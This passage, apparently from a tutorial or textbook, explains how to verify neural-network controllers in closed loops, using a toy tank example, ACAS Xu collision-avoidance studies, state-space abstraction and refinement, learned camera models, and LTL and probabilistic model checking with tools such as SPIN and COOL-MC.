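The claim that the tank network never boosts on levels 6 to 8 is false, but G ¬boost is still true if the loop never reaches 8. The one-step query can't settle this, because it contains no starting level, no demand and no rule for the next level. (A later section settles the matter by exhaustive search.)

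A successful one-step check proves the closed-loop claim if the checked region contains every input the loop can produce. The network never boosts at levels 0 to 7, so proving that the level always stays in that range would prove G ¬boost, but that proof has to account for the plant's behavior.

Genin, Papusha and colleagues divide the work in this way in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*. In their simplified game, two aircraft fly towards each other at equal horizontal speed. One tries to intercept the other, whose vertical acceleration is controlled by a small network. An analysis of the motion identifies the critical states, in which the second aircraft can still avoid the intruder but only by taking a suitable action immediately. If the network selects such an action in every critical state, the aircraft avoids all collisions. The remaining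 work is a set of one-step checks, which Genin and colleagues gave to a general-purpose solver.

They divided the state space into 23.2 million cubes, of which 185,000 were critical. The solver verified only 21,400 of the critical cubes, about 12 per cent, and found counterexamples in over 90 per cent of the others. When they sampled scenarios at random, only 9.9 per cent entered a critical cube. Most of the one-step failures were therefore in states that most runs never reach, but 9.9 per cent is far too many to ignore in a collision-avoidance system.

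*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) also analyses the network separately from the plant's motion. It starts with a set of actions already proved safe for unlimited time, then checks that the network chooses only actions from that set.

### ACAS Xu: what the networks do in one step

The best-known example of a control loop that is unsafe despite proofs about its network is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it gives its own aircraft, the ownship, one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The original design stores its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is too large for older aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table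 in less than 3 megabytes.

Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues tested ten one-step properties. Their results for six of them were mixed:

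| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the clear-of-conflict score is at most 1,500 | 45 | proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
| 2. Same situation: clear of conflict is never the worst advisory | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 | proved for all |
| 4. Intruder close ahead, moving away but slower than the ownship: never clear of conflict | 42 | proved for all |
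| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: only clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | violated |

Katz and colleagues proved the remaining four properties for one network each. The proofs of property 1 took about 110 hours in total. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive units, but Reluplex split on relatively few of the ReLUs. They report the maximum depth of nested splits for every property except property 7. Averaged over the networks tested for each property, this depth ranges from 21 to 69.

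Property 7 is the closest to "the controller never takes this action", and it is the only one for which Reluplex gave no answer for any network. It covers every direction, every heading and the full range of speeds. Property 3 covers only distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, a narrow cone ahead of the ownship and speeds near the top of the range.

The 35 violations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so after advising a turn they can rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8 was a real disagreement with the lookup table, and simulations had shown it too. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues say their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee that its proofs are sound.

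### ACAS Xu: what happens in the loop

None of these properties states that the aircraft avoid each other. In a collision-avoidance system, each advisory changes the aircraft's heading and therefore the next input, so a series of individually reasonable advisories can still end in a collision. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) argued that a safety guarantee must include the system's dynamics. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that no one had yet proved that the ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions from every initial state.

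Bak and Tran (2022) check the whole control loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. Their assumptions favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows every advisory exactly and at once. Each run starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. A run is unsafe if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. Bak and Tran check this once a second, so a "safe" result doesn't cover the moments in between.

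They round the state before it enters the network, so they don't have to reason about ReLUs. At first they rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. All states that round to the same values get the same advisory, which can be found by running the network once. This works for a network of any size, as long as it has few inputs.

The search runs backwards from the collisions. The grid gives 4 position cells, 11 ranges of ownship speed, 12 of intruder speed and 240 of heading. Multiplied by five previous advisories and two cases for vertical motion, that makes 1,267,200 sets of unsafe states. For each set, the algorithm does the following:

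1. It computes exactly which states one second earlier lead into the set under a given advisory. This is possible because the aircraft's motion under a fixed turn rate is linear in the variables used.
2. It runs the networks on the rounded versions of those states and keeps only the states in which they issue that advisory.
3. It repeats both steps from the remaining states, until none are left or it reaches a valid initial state.

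If no set leads back to an initial state, the rounded system is safe. Otherwise, Bak and Tran start the original, unrounded system from an initial state in the violating run. If the aircraft don't collide, Bak and Tran halve one of the rounding sizes and search again.

The first search usually found a violation in less than a minute, and the aircraft also collided in the original system. In one case the ownship flew at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The network advised turns from the moment the intruder came into range, but 56 seconds later the aircraft were 309 feet apart. The advice came too late for such a slow aircraft, and Bak and Tran suggest retraining the networks for a longer range.

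In another, more worrying case, the ownship was flying at 114 feet per second and already moving clear of a fast intruder behind it when the network advised a weak right turn. The turn steered it back into the intruder's path, and the aircraft came within 254 feet of each other. Without the system there would have been no collision. The proofs of properties 3 and 4 don't conflict with this result, because both properties apply only when the ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more.

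A third collision, with an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second, points to a likely fault in how the network receives its input. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right just as the angle to the intruder wrapped around from −180 to 180 degrees. The two values describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for a narrower range, with the ownship at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and finer rounding. They checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof doesn't cover the original networks, which may give different advice between the rounded points. It would apply in flight if the aircraft used the rounded version, which Bak and Tran consider an attractive option for certification. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they again found a collision in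 the original system.

They also compared their backward search with random testing under the same assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch of 1.5 million simulations produced about 17 collisions on average. With changing vertical separation, the average was 0.07, so most batches produced none. In 150 million simulations of the second kind, no colliding ownship flew faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second. Simulation would have shown that the system was unsafe, but not that collisions could occur at such high speeds.

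### Where the tools stand

Most current tools perform one-step checks. In the survey by Marzari and colleagues, the table of methods has only three multi-step entries. Two of these give probabilistic guarantees, and one of those two is the only entry in the table that uses temporal logic. Marzari and colleagues attribute the imbalance mainly to the amount of computation that multi-step checks need. A multi-step check has to model the plant and follow the loop over time, and an LTL formula adds an automaton that can make the combined system exponentially larger.

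One-step checking also has standard file formats for networks and properties, and a yearly competition that compares the tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, in which the organisers ran every tool on the same kind of hardware. In the survey's comparison on reinforcement-learning controllers, tools that propagate bounds scaled better than exact solvers as the number of queries grew. Marzari and colleagues found no standardised benchmarks for multi-step checks, but there have been some common tests. Bak and Tran cite the 2021 report of a competition category for neural-network control systems.

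The survey also covers tools that return the whole set of violating inputs instead of a single one. For the tank on levels 6 to 8, this set is every level above 7.5. The set is useful for a closed-loop check because it identifies the states that the loop must never reach, but computing it exactly is slow. On a network for vertical collision avoidance, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a sampling-based method took 0.3 seconds and found 90.5 per cent of the set. The faster method's result can guide retraining, but it can't support a proof that the loop avoids every violating state, because it misses nearly a tenth of them.

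## Building a model that covers every behaviour

A closed-loop check needs a model of everything that can affect the next action. If the model leaves out something the real loop can do, the checker may prove a formula that the real loop violates. Modellers therefore prefer to include extra behaviour, because any proof still holds for the real loop, although the checker may report violations that could never happen.

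### What goes into the model

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines each step of a transition system as a triple (s, a, s′) of state, action and next state. The plant has steps for every action, and adding the controller removes the steps whose action the controller wouldn't take. At level 4, the tank alone could go to any level from 3 to 7, but the network pumps there, so only 5 and 6 remain.

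Most controllers receive sensor readings instead of the exact state. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, write one step of such a loop as a set of possible next states:

next(s) = { s + (F(s) + B·u(h(s, ξ)) + ε)·δ : ε ∈ E, ξ ∈ Ξ }

- F describes how the plant moves by itself, B how the action affects it, and δ is the length of a step.
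- ε is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, and can be any member of the set E.
- h is the observation function. It turns the state and outside conditions ξ, such as the lighting, into the controller's input.
- u is the network.

For the tank, h returns the level, and the disturbance is the demand d. At every step, d, ε and ξ can each take any value in their ranges, with no probabilities assigned to those values.

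Wide ranges are safe but can cause false alarms. Suppose the modeller allows for rain by letting d be −1 as well as 0 or 1. The level can then go 4, 5, 8, and the network boosts. If the tank has a lid, this never happens in a real run. Letting values change freely at every step can also allow behaviours that the real system never shows. Akinwande and colleagues let the lighting and other conditions change independently from one step to the next, although they held them fixed within each run used to train their camera model.

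If a policy has memory, the model's state must include that memory. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. Hosseini and colleagues describe the network as a function that takes the current observation and hidden state and returns an action and the next hidden state. Each state of the model therefore consists of the plant's state and the hidden state, and the initial states must include the hidden state's starting values.

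A model can leave out the controller's memory if it permits every action that the memory could lead to, but this adds runs that the controller never produces. Suppose another tank controller never pumped twice in a row. A model that didn't record its last action would have to permit both pump and idle at level 5, so it would also contain runs with two pumps in a row.

Memory also lets errors build up. In an example from Hosseini and colleagues, two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and a memory value z starts at 0. At each step, z becomes ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z). The first inner ReLU is never larger than the second, so z stays at 0. But interval arithmetic bounds each inner ReLU separately, which allows their difference to be as large as 1, so the upper bound on z grows by 1 at each step.

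A randomised policy draws its action from a probability distribution. For a yes-or-no claim, the model permits every action whose probability is above 0 and ignores the probabilities themselves. This makes many "never" claims false, because softmax, the usual function for turning scores into probabilities, gives every action a probability above 0. Applied to the tank network's scores at level 4, softmax would give a 10 per cent chance of a boost at the first step. Some controllers sample actions during training but take the highest-scoring action in use, and the model should represent the version in use. If that version does sample, the designer can block the forbidden action or ask for a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer.

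### Why a proof about the model carries over

Let R be the set of traces of the real loop and M the set of traces of the model. Suppose M contains all of R.

1. If the model satisfies a formula φ, then φ is true of every trace in M.
2. Every trace in R is also in M.
3. So φ is true of every trace in R, which means that the real loop satisfies φ.

The argument works for every LTL formula φ, including liveness properties. It doesn't work for the CTL formula EF boost, because a run with a boost may exist in the model but not in the real loop.

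For the same reason, a violation in the model might not occur in the real loop. A counterexample is spurious if its trace is in M but not in R. A failed check of G ¬boost on such a model therefore doesn't show that the tank can boost.

Nobody can compare infinitely many infinite traces one by one, so modellers compare single steps. They match each real state to a model state with the same labels and then check two conditions:

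- Every real initial state matches an initial state of the model.
- Whenever the real loop can step from s to s′, the model can step from the match of s to the match of s′.

Every real run then has a run in the model with the same trace. A model that only approximates the real loop can fail the second condition. For example, Hosseini and colleagues replace the trigonometric functions in their plants with piecewise-linear approximations. To cover the original equations, such a model must also allow for the largest approximation error, for instance as an extra disturbance.

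### Dividing the state space into cells

A plant with a continuous state has infinitely many states, but a modeller can group them into finitely many cells and treat each cell as one state. For each cell, the modeller needs to know which actions the network can select somewhere in it and which cells those actions can lead to. A one-step check finds the actions, and the model then permits each of them everywhere in the cell.

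Suppose we group the tank's levels into three cells: {3, 4, 5}, {6, 7, 8}, and all levels of 9 and above. The network pumps at every level in {3, 4, 5}. In {6, 7, 8}, it idles at 6 and 7 and boosts at 8, so the model permits both idling and boosting at all three levels.

| Cell | Action | Levels after one step | Next cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| {3, 4, 5} | pump | 4 to 7 | {3, 4, 5} or {6, 7, 8} |
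| {6, 7, 8} | idle | 5 to 8 | {3, 4, 5} or {6, 7, 8} |
| {6, 7, 8} | boost | 8 to 11 | {6, 7, 8} or 9 and above |

Matching states must have the same labels, so the cell {6, 7, 8} needs two copies in the model, one labelled "idle" and one labelled "boost". Each label about levels must also have the same truth value throughout a cell. This rules out the cell {7, 8, 9}, because x ≤ 8 is true at 7 and 8 but false at 9.

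In this model, a run can start in {3, 4, 5}, move to {6, 7, 8} and boost. The checker reports that G ¬boost and G (x ≤ 8) both fail, the second because the boost can lead to level 9 or above. To test the counterexample, we replay it from the real starting level, 4. The only level in {6, 7, 8} that the tank can reach from 4 in one step is 6, and the network idles there, so the counterexample is spurious.

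It occurs because the model permits a boost at levels 6 and 7, where the network idles, and because the model no longer records that the level is 6 after the step into {6, 7, 8}.

Cells can be defined by predicates, which are yes-or-no facts such as x ≤ 5, instead of by ranges chosen in advance. States that agree on every predicate belong to the same cell. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a method by Vinzent and colleagues that defines cells this way. On planning problems, the method did better than the standard form of predicate abstraction, which ignores the policy. But the user has to supply the predicates and needs a formal model of the problem and full access to the network.

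### Refining the cells

The false alarm disappears if we split {6, 7, 8} into {6, 7} and {8}. From {3, 4, 5}, a pump leads to levels 4 to 7, so the next cell is {3, 4, 5} or {6, 7}. The interval bounds in the previous section showed that the network always idles in {6, 7}, so the next level from there is between 5 and 7. No step from these two cells enters {8}. The model therefore satisfies G ¬boost and G (x ≤ 8), and so does the tank.

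The replay reached level 6, but only level 8 produces a boost, so the cut must put 6 and 8 in different cells. Splitting the cell into {6} and {7, 8} would do this, but a pump from {3, 4, 5} could still lead to {7, 8}, where the model permits a boost. Removing this spurious run, which passes through level 7, would require a second cut.

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) automates this procedure:

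1. Check the formula on the coarse model. If it holds, stop.
2. Otherwise, replay the counterexample on the original system. If it is a real violation, stop.
3. If it is spurious, refine the model to exclude it and return to step 1.

The method dates from a 2000 conference paper. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) applies it to neural networks, simplifying the network instead of the state space. In *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022), the simplification repeatedly merges pairs of neurons that have the same type of effect on the output. The smaller network over-approximates the original, and refinement splits merged neurons again. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out that refinement must end, because after finitely many steps the abstract network is identical to the original. Cells in a continuous space, however, can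 be halved forever, so tools that split them set a minimum size, a maximum depth or a time limit.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides undecided cells, or sets of starting states, into "mixed" and "loose". A mixed cell contains some starting states that satisfy the property and some that violate it. For the tank, {6, 7, 8} is mixed because only a run that starts at 8 boosts. Tighter bounds cannot decide a mixed cell, so it has to be split. In a loose cell, all the starting states have the same verdict, but the bounds are too wide to show it. The cell {3, 4, 5} was loose in the coarse model.

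Geng and colleagues split mixed cells along the estimated boundary between satisfying and violating states, and loose cells along the state variable that most changes the controller's actions. In a test where a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, this left 8.18 per cent of the starting states undecided when time ran out, compared with 21.88 per cent when they halved cells along every variable.

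### An aircraft policy in cells

In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Katz, Julian and colleagues used cells to check networks that tell an aircraft to climb or descend. (This is Sydney Katz; Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.) The networks are loosely based on ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. Each network scores nine advisories using four inputs: the other aircraft's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, and the time until they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally. The previous advisory determines which network runs.

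The division starts with one cell that covers every input. A one-step verifier finds all the advisories the network can give in that cell. If there are several, the program splits the cell and repeats the check on the parts, until each part has only one advisory or reaches a minimum size. To save time, the program first runs the network at the corners of a cell. If the corners give different advisories, the cell needs splitting, and the program uses the corner results to choose which inputs to split. Dividing the full set of inputs this way took 656 seconds, compared with an estimated 16,000 seconds for a uniform grid.

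With these cells, a yes-or-no check could determine whether any run in the model reaches a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. But Katz and colleagues argue that once a model allows enough variation in the aircraft's accelerations, some very unlikely sequence will probably cause a collision, and the check will report the whole system as unsafe. They therefore calculated an upper bound P(c) on the probability of a collision from each cell c. It is 1 for collision cells, and for the others it is

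P(c) = maxₐ Σᵢ pᵢ · max P(c′)

The first maximum is over the advisories possible in c. For each advisory, pᵢ is the probability of the i-th combination of accelerations, and the second maximum is over the cells c′ to which that combination can lead. The two maxima correspond to the two causes of the tank's false alarm. The first uses the worst advisory possible anywhere in the cell, and the second uses the worst position after the step. P(c) can therefore be too high but never too low.

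The effect of refinement was large. Katz and colleagues first tested a simpler version in which the other aircraft always descends at 90 feet per second:

| Cells | Time for the model check | Bound on collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

Splitting by advisory alone produced the 340,000 cells, and a bound of 1.0 gives no information about safety. The improvement came mainly from also splitting cells whose possible next cells had very different probabilities. A uniform grid at the smallest cell size would have needed 236 million cells.

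The full version took about 10 days on nine processor cores. For encounters that begin 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, the bound was 0.0473 if both aircraft start in level flight and 0.0605 in the worst case, and neither bound rules out a collision.

Both also depend on assumed probabilities. The other aircraft accelerates up, down or not at all, with equal probability, and never at more than an eighth of gravity. The controlled aircraft responds to each advisory one second late and, after an advisory to change or limit its vertical speed, accelerates the wrong way 20 per cent of the time. The networks receive the state without sensor error. Katz and colleagues say that the method would not scale to controllers that take images as input, because the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

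### A camera built as a network

Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, model how the camera produces images, which avoids dividing up the space of images. Their controller lands an aircraft using a 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white image of the runway's two edges. They built a second network that computes this image from the aircraft's position and pitch, and connected its output to the controller's input. Together the two form a single network from state to action, which ordinary one-step verifiers can check.

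The camera network's weights are derived from the geometry of an ideal pinhole camera, not learned. Such a camera divides by distance, which a ReLU network cannot do exactly because it computes only piecewise linear functions. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft's state by where the end points of a runway edge appear in the image. The change of coordinates then does the division, and the network only has to draw the line between the two points.

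A pixel is 1 if the line crosses one of its four sides. The test for a crossing compares the signs of linear expressions. ReLUs can do this exactly, because a and b do not have opposite signs when |a + b| = |a| + |b|, and |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). The full test takes 68 ReLUs per pixel, or 17,408 for each runway edge. A line that lies wholly inside one pixel crosses none of its sides, so the test misses it and the pixel stays 0.

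For the closed loop, they divided the new coordinates into 16³, or 4,096, cells. They calculated the next state from the centre of each cell and added a margin to cover the cell's other points. The size of the margin depends on μ, the most by which the network's action elsewhere in the cell can differ from its action at the centre. Good bounds on this difference are hard to compute, so they worked backwards:

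1. They chose a value of μ and built the finite model with the corresponding margin.
2. They checked the LTL formula on that model and repeated the process with larger values of μ, up to 1.1.
3. They used a one-step verifier to check that the network's actions within each cell really stay within μ of its action at the centre.

If every cell passes, each step of the real loop has a matching step in the finite model. So if the formula holds for the model, it also holds for the real loop.

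Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the network satisfied the formula G ¬unsafe, where "unsafe" is a region around one particular combination of position, altitude and pitch. The search of the finite model covered 20 steps of a tenth of a second each, so the result applies to two seconds of flight. Building and checking the finite model took between 2,000 and 7,000 seconds, depending on μ. The one-step checks took 76 seconds per cell on average. Santa Cruz and Shoukry give timings for 100 random cells and for cells 1 to 500. At the same rate, all 4,096 cells would take about three and a half days.

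The study also assumes a noise-free image, no wind, and an aircraft flying at a constant speed in line with the runway. The margin requires a known limit on how quickly two nearby flight paths can separate. More pixels would slow every part of the check.

### Cameras learned from data

Most scenes are more complex than two straight lines. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) lists other ways to handle perception, including approximate abstractions of the perception system and simplified networks. Another approach is to train a network to generate an image from the plant's state and use it in place of the camera. A proof about the loop with this learned camera covers the real loop only if the network can produce every image that matters, and researchers usually test this only on samples. Santa Cruz and Shoukry object to learned models for this reason. Akinwande and colleagues accept that their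 guarantee holds only as far as the camera model is faithful.

Designs differ in how much the image can vary when the state stays the same. Earlier work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which take random noise as an extra input. This noise has no physical meaning, so a proof for a range of noise values doesn't correspond to any known range of weather or lighting. Geng and colleagues remove the noise, so each state produces exactly one image. They also train the model to reproduce the controller's actions, because errors in parts of the image that the controller ignores don't affect the loop. Their bounds on how close a run comes to violating the property were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. But if the real image also depends on the lighting, a model with one image per state leaves out real behaviour.

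Akinwande and colleagues put the variation back as a few physical quantities, each with a stated range. They also developed a new checking procedure and tested it on an emergency-braking system. With a GAN simulating the camera, the procedure marked every cell of starting states as safe or unsafe, whereas the best earlier verifier had left 38 per cent of the state space undecided. With their own camera model and colour images, it decided over 80 per cent. The procedure marks a whole cell as unsafe if it finds one unsafe run from that cell.

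## Exhaustive search when the states are finite

If a model has finitely many states, a program can decide whether a given LTL formula holds on it by visiting every reachable state. The answer is exact for the model. When the model over-approximates the real loop, as the cells in the previous section do, a formula that holds on the model also holds on the loop. A failure may come only from the approximation, so the user has to replay it on the loop to see whether it is real.

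### The general algorithm

The algorithm searches for a run that violates the formula φ. If there is no such run, φ holds.

1. Negate the formula. A run violates φ exactly when it satisfies ¬φ.
2. Translate ¬φ into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads a trace and accepts it exactly when ¬φ is true of it.
3. Form the product of the model and the automaton. Each product state is a pair (s, q) of a model state and an automaton state. It can step to (s′, q′) if the model can step from s to s′ and the automaton can move from q to q′ when it reads the labels of s.
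4. Search the product for an accepting cycle, which is a cycle that contains an accepting state and that an initial pair can reach. If there is one, the path to it and the cycle together form a lasso that violates φ.

Because a trace never ends, the automaton accepts it if it can read the trace in a way that visits accepting states infinitely often. Vardi, in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*, pictures a green light that comes on at every visit to an accepting state. A finite product has finitely many pairs, so an infinite run must visit some of them infinitely often. An accepting run therefore exists exactly when a reachable cycle contains a pair whose automaton state is accepting.

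Take the formula G F idle, "the controller idles infinitely often". Its negation is F G ¬idle, "from some point on, the controller never idles". The automaton for the negation has two states:

- "Wait" is the initial state and is not accepting. The automaton can stay there whatever the labels are, and it can move to "commit" when the label is not "idle".
- "Commit" is accepting. The automaton can stay there as long as the label is not "idle". If it reads "idle", it has no move and the run ends.

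Each automaton state represents a condition that the rest of the trace must satisfy. The condition is F G ¬idle in "wait" and G ¬idle in "commit". Because "wait" is not accepting, an accepting run can't stay there forever.

The product with the tank has at most 4 × 2 = 8 pairs, and seven of them are reachable.

| Pair | Label read | Next pairs |
|---|---|---|
| (4, wait) | pump | 5 or 6, with wait or commit |
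| (5, wait) | pump | 6 or 7, with wait or commit |
| (6, wait) | idle | 5 or 6, with wait |
| (7, wait) | idle | 6 or 7, with wait |
| (5, commit) | pump | 6 or 7, with commit |
| (6, commit) | idle | none |
| (7, commit) | idle | none |

None of the pairs with "commit" lies on a cycle, so no run violates the formula and the tank satisfies G F idle.

The automaton has to be nondeterministic so that it can guess when the last idle step has passed. Vardi proves that no deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the traces in which a label occurs only finitely often. If one did, then each time it reached an accepting state, we could add another idle step to the trace, followed by non-idle steps until it reached an accepting state again. Repeating this forever would produce a trace with infinitely many idle steps, which the automaton would still accept.

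The formula F (x = 6), for example, fails. The automaton for its negation, G (x ≠ 6), has one accepting state and no move at level 6. The only infinite run left in the product is 4, 5, then 7 forever, and the step from 7 to itself is an accepting cycle. Pnueli sketched much the same search in 1977.

Under the fairness assumption that demand is 1 infinitely often, the cycle must also contain a step with demand 1. The step from 7 to itself has demand 0, so no cycle qualifies and F (x = 6) becomes true. Requiring both conditions at the same step would be a mistake. Vardi gives two automata that accept the same trace but are never in their accepting states at the same time. His construction adds a pointer that switches to the other automaton each time the current one reaches an accepting state.

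Negating φ before translating it into an automaton adds only one symbol to the formula. If we translated φ itself, we would have to check that the automaton accepts every trace of the model. That means looking for a trace it rejects, which in general requires an automaton for the complement. For a Büchi automaton with n states, the complement can need roughly 2 to the power n log n states.

### What the search costs

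A search for accepting cycles can run in time proportional to the number of pairs and steps in the product. The number of pairs is at most the number of model states times the number of automaton states. Each automaton state represents a set of requirements from the formula, so the number of automaton states can grow exponentially with the formula's length. The search time therefore grows linearly with the size of the model and can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

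Most formulas people check are short, so the size of the model is usually the bottleneck. Each new variable multiplies that size, so ten variables with ten values each have ten billion combinations. Checkers reduce the work by building the product during the search, which lets them skip unreachable pairs and stop at the first accepting cycle.

### Never claims

SPIN is a model checker whose modelling language is called Promela. Its users call the automaton for the negated formula a "never claim", because it describes what must never happen. According to the manual page Promela's *never*, never claims are equivalent to Büchi automata. For the requirement G ¬boost, the claim can be written as follows:

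```
never {
  do
  :: !boost
  :: boost -> break
  od
}
```

The loop continues until there is a boost. The claim then reaches its closing brace, which SPIN treats as an accepting state that repeats forever, so SPIN reports an error.

A claim may contain only conditions, since an assignment or a message could change the system being checked. The claim also reads the initial state before the system takes its first step. The manual page shows how this can cause a false alarm when the claim reads a variable the program hasn't set yet.

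The manual page recommends generating claims from LTL formulas instead of writing them by hand. Spot, a software library for temporal logic and automata, can also generate them. The command in Spot's *Translating an LTL formula into a never claim* doesn't negate the formula, so to check G ¬boost, the user must enter the negation, F boost. If the user entered G ¬boost, SPIN would report the safe runs as errors.

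### Why an invariant needs only a reachability search

In the claim for G ¬boost, one boost leads to a state that accepts whatever follows. Every model state has a successor, so any path to a boost extends to an endless accepting run. The checker therefore only has to find out whether a state with a boost is reachable, which it can do without looking for cycles or using the automaton.

For an invariant G φ, a breadth-first search works like this:

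1. Put the initial states in a queue and mark them as seen.
2. Take the next state from the queue. If φ is false there, stop and return the path that led to it.
3. Otherwise, add each successor that isn't yet marked as seen to the queue, and mark it.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty. Then G φ holds.

The search ends because it adds each state to the queue at most once. It misses no reachable state, because it marks all the initial states and every successor of each state it takes from the queue. It visits states in order of their distance from the start, so the first violation it finds is one that can be reached in the fewest steps.

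| Layer | Level | Action | Next level if d = 0 | Next level if d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | pump | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | pump | 7 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | idle | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | idle | 7 | 6 |

From level 4, the search finds levels 5 and 6. From those it finds 7, and from 7 it finds nothing new, so it ends with four states and eight transitions. The network doesn't boost at any of these levels, and none is above 8, so the tank satisfies both G ¬boost and G (x ≤ 8).

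The network does boost at level 8, as the one-step check showed, but the loop never reaches that level. The infinitely many other levels don't matter because the search never generates them. If rain could make the demand −1, the search would reach level 8 in the second layer and could return the path 4, 7, 8, which is shorter than any counterexample that first goes through both 5 and 6.

The same search works for every safety property that a monitor can turn into an invariant.

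### Querying a network one state at a time

In the tank search, we ran the network once for each level and never looked at its weights. COOL-MC, a tool for checking controllers trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), works in the same way. The user describes the plant in the modelling language PRISM, which lists what each action does and with what probability. If the chance of no demand were 0.001, the tank's pump action could be written like this:

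```
[pump] x<=18 -> 0.001:(x'=x+2) + 0.999:(x'=x+1);
```

A PRISM variable needs a range, here 0 to 20, and the condition x<=18 keeps the next level within it. This limit doesn't affect the result, because the level never goes above 7 in the loop.

The plant model permits every available action in each state. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, sets out how the tool keeps only the part that the controller can reach. Starting from the initial state, it does the following:

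1. If the state is already in the reduced model, or has no bearing on the property, skip it.
2. Otherwise, add the state and its labels.
3. Run the network on the state to get its action.
4. For each next state to which that action can lead with a probability above 0, record the step and its probability, then repeat from step 1 for that state.

The result is a Markov chain, a transition system in which every step has a probability and no choices remain. COOL-MC passes it to Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems.

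Because this method only runs the network, it doesn't depend on the network's design, and a larger network only makes each query slower. One-step verifiers, by contrast, have to reason about every ReLU. But the plant needs a finite set of states and a known model, and the network must always choose the same action in the same state. (A later section describes tools that replace the network with a simpler policy before checking.)

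The check also covers any rule applied between the network and the plant. For example, if the network picks an unavailable action, COOL-MC substitutes the first available one in alphabetical order. A proof that an action never occurs therefore holds for the deployed system only if it makes the same substitution.

### When "never" means probability zero

Studies that use COOL-MC state their properties in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) rather than LTL. A PCTL property sets a bound on a probability. For example, P≤0.01(F collision) means that a collision eventually occurs with probability at most 0.01. Storm can also return the probability itself.

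The two logics agree on claims that something never happens. A violation takes finitely many steps, each with probability above 0, so in a finite Markov chain ¬F a holds exactly when the probability of F a is 0. The logics can disagree on claims that something must happen, because F a can have probability 1 and still fail on some path.

A probability that Storm reports as 0 may not be exactly 0, because its calculations can have small numerical errors. Suppose the chain has n states and every possible step has a probability of at least m. If a is reachable, the shortest path to it has at most n − 1 steps, so the probability of F a is at least m to the power n − 1. For the tank with m = 0.001, this bound is one in a billion. For a chain with thousands of states, it can be too small for a computer to distinguish from 0. A reachability search avoids the problem because it only checks whether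 each step is possible.

### What the yes-or-no answer leaves out

The formula ¬F (x = 7) fails for the tank as long as demand can be either 0 or 1, however rarely it is 0. Suppose demand is 0 at each step with probability 0.001, independently of the other steps. The level then almost always goes from 4 to 5 and alternates between 6 and 5. It can rise to 7 only when demand is 0 at level 5, and the first 100 steps usually include 50 from that level. The chance of reaching 7 within 100 steps is therefore about 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 5 per cent.

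| Chance of no demand in a step | Chance of reaching 7 within 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | about 0.05% |
| 0.001 | about 5% |
| 0.5 | almost 100% |

The yes-or-no answer is the same in all three rows.

### Language models as controllers

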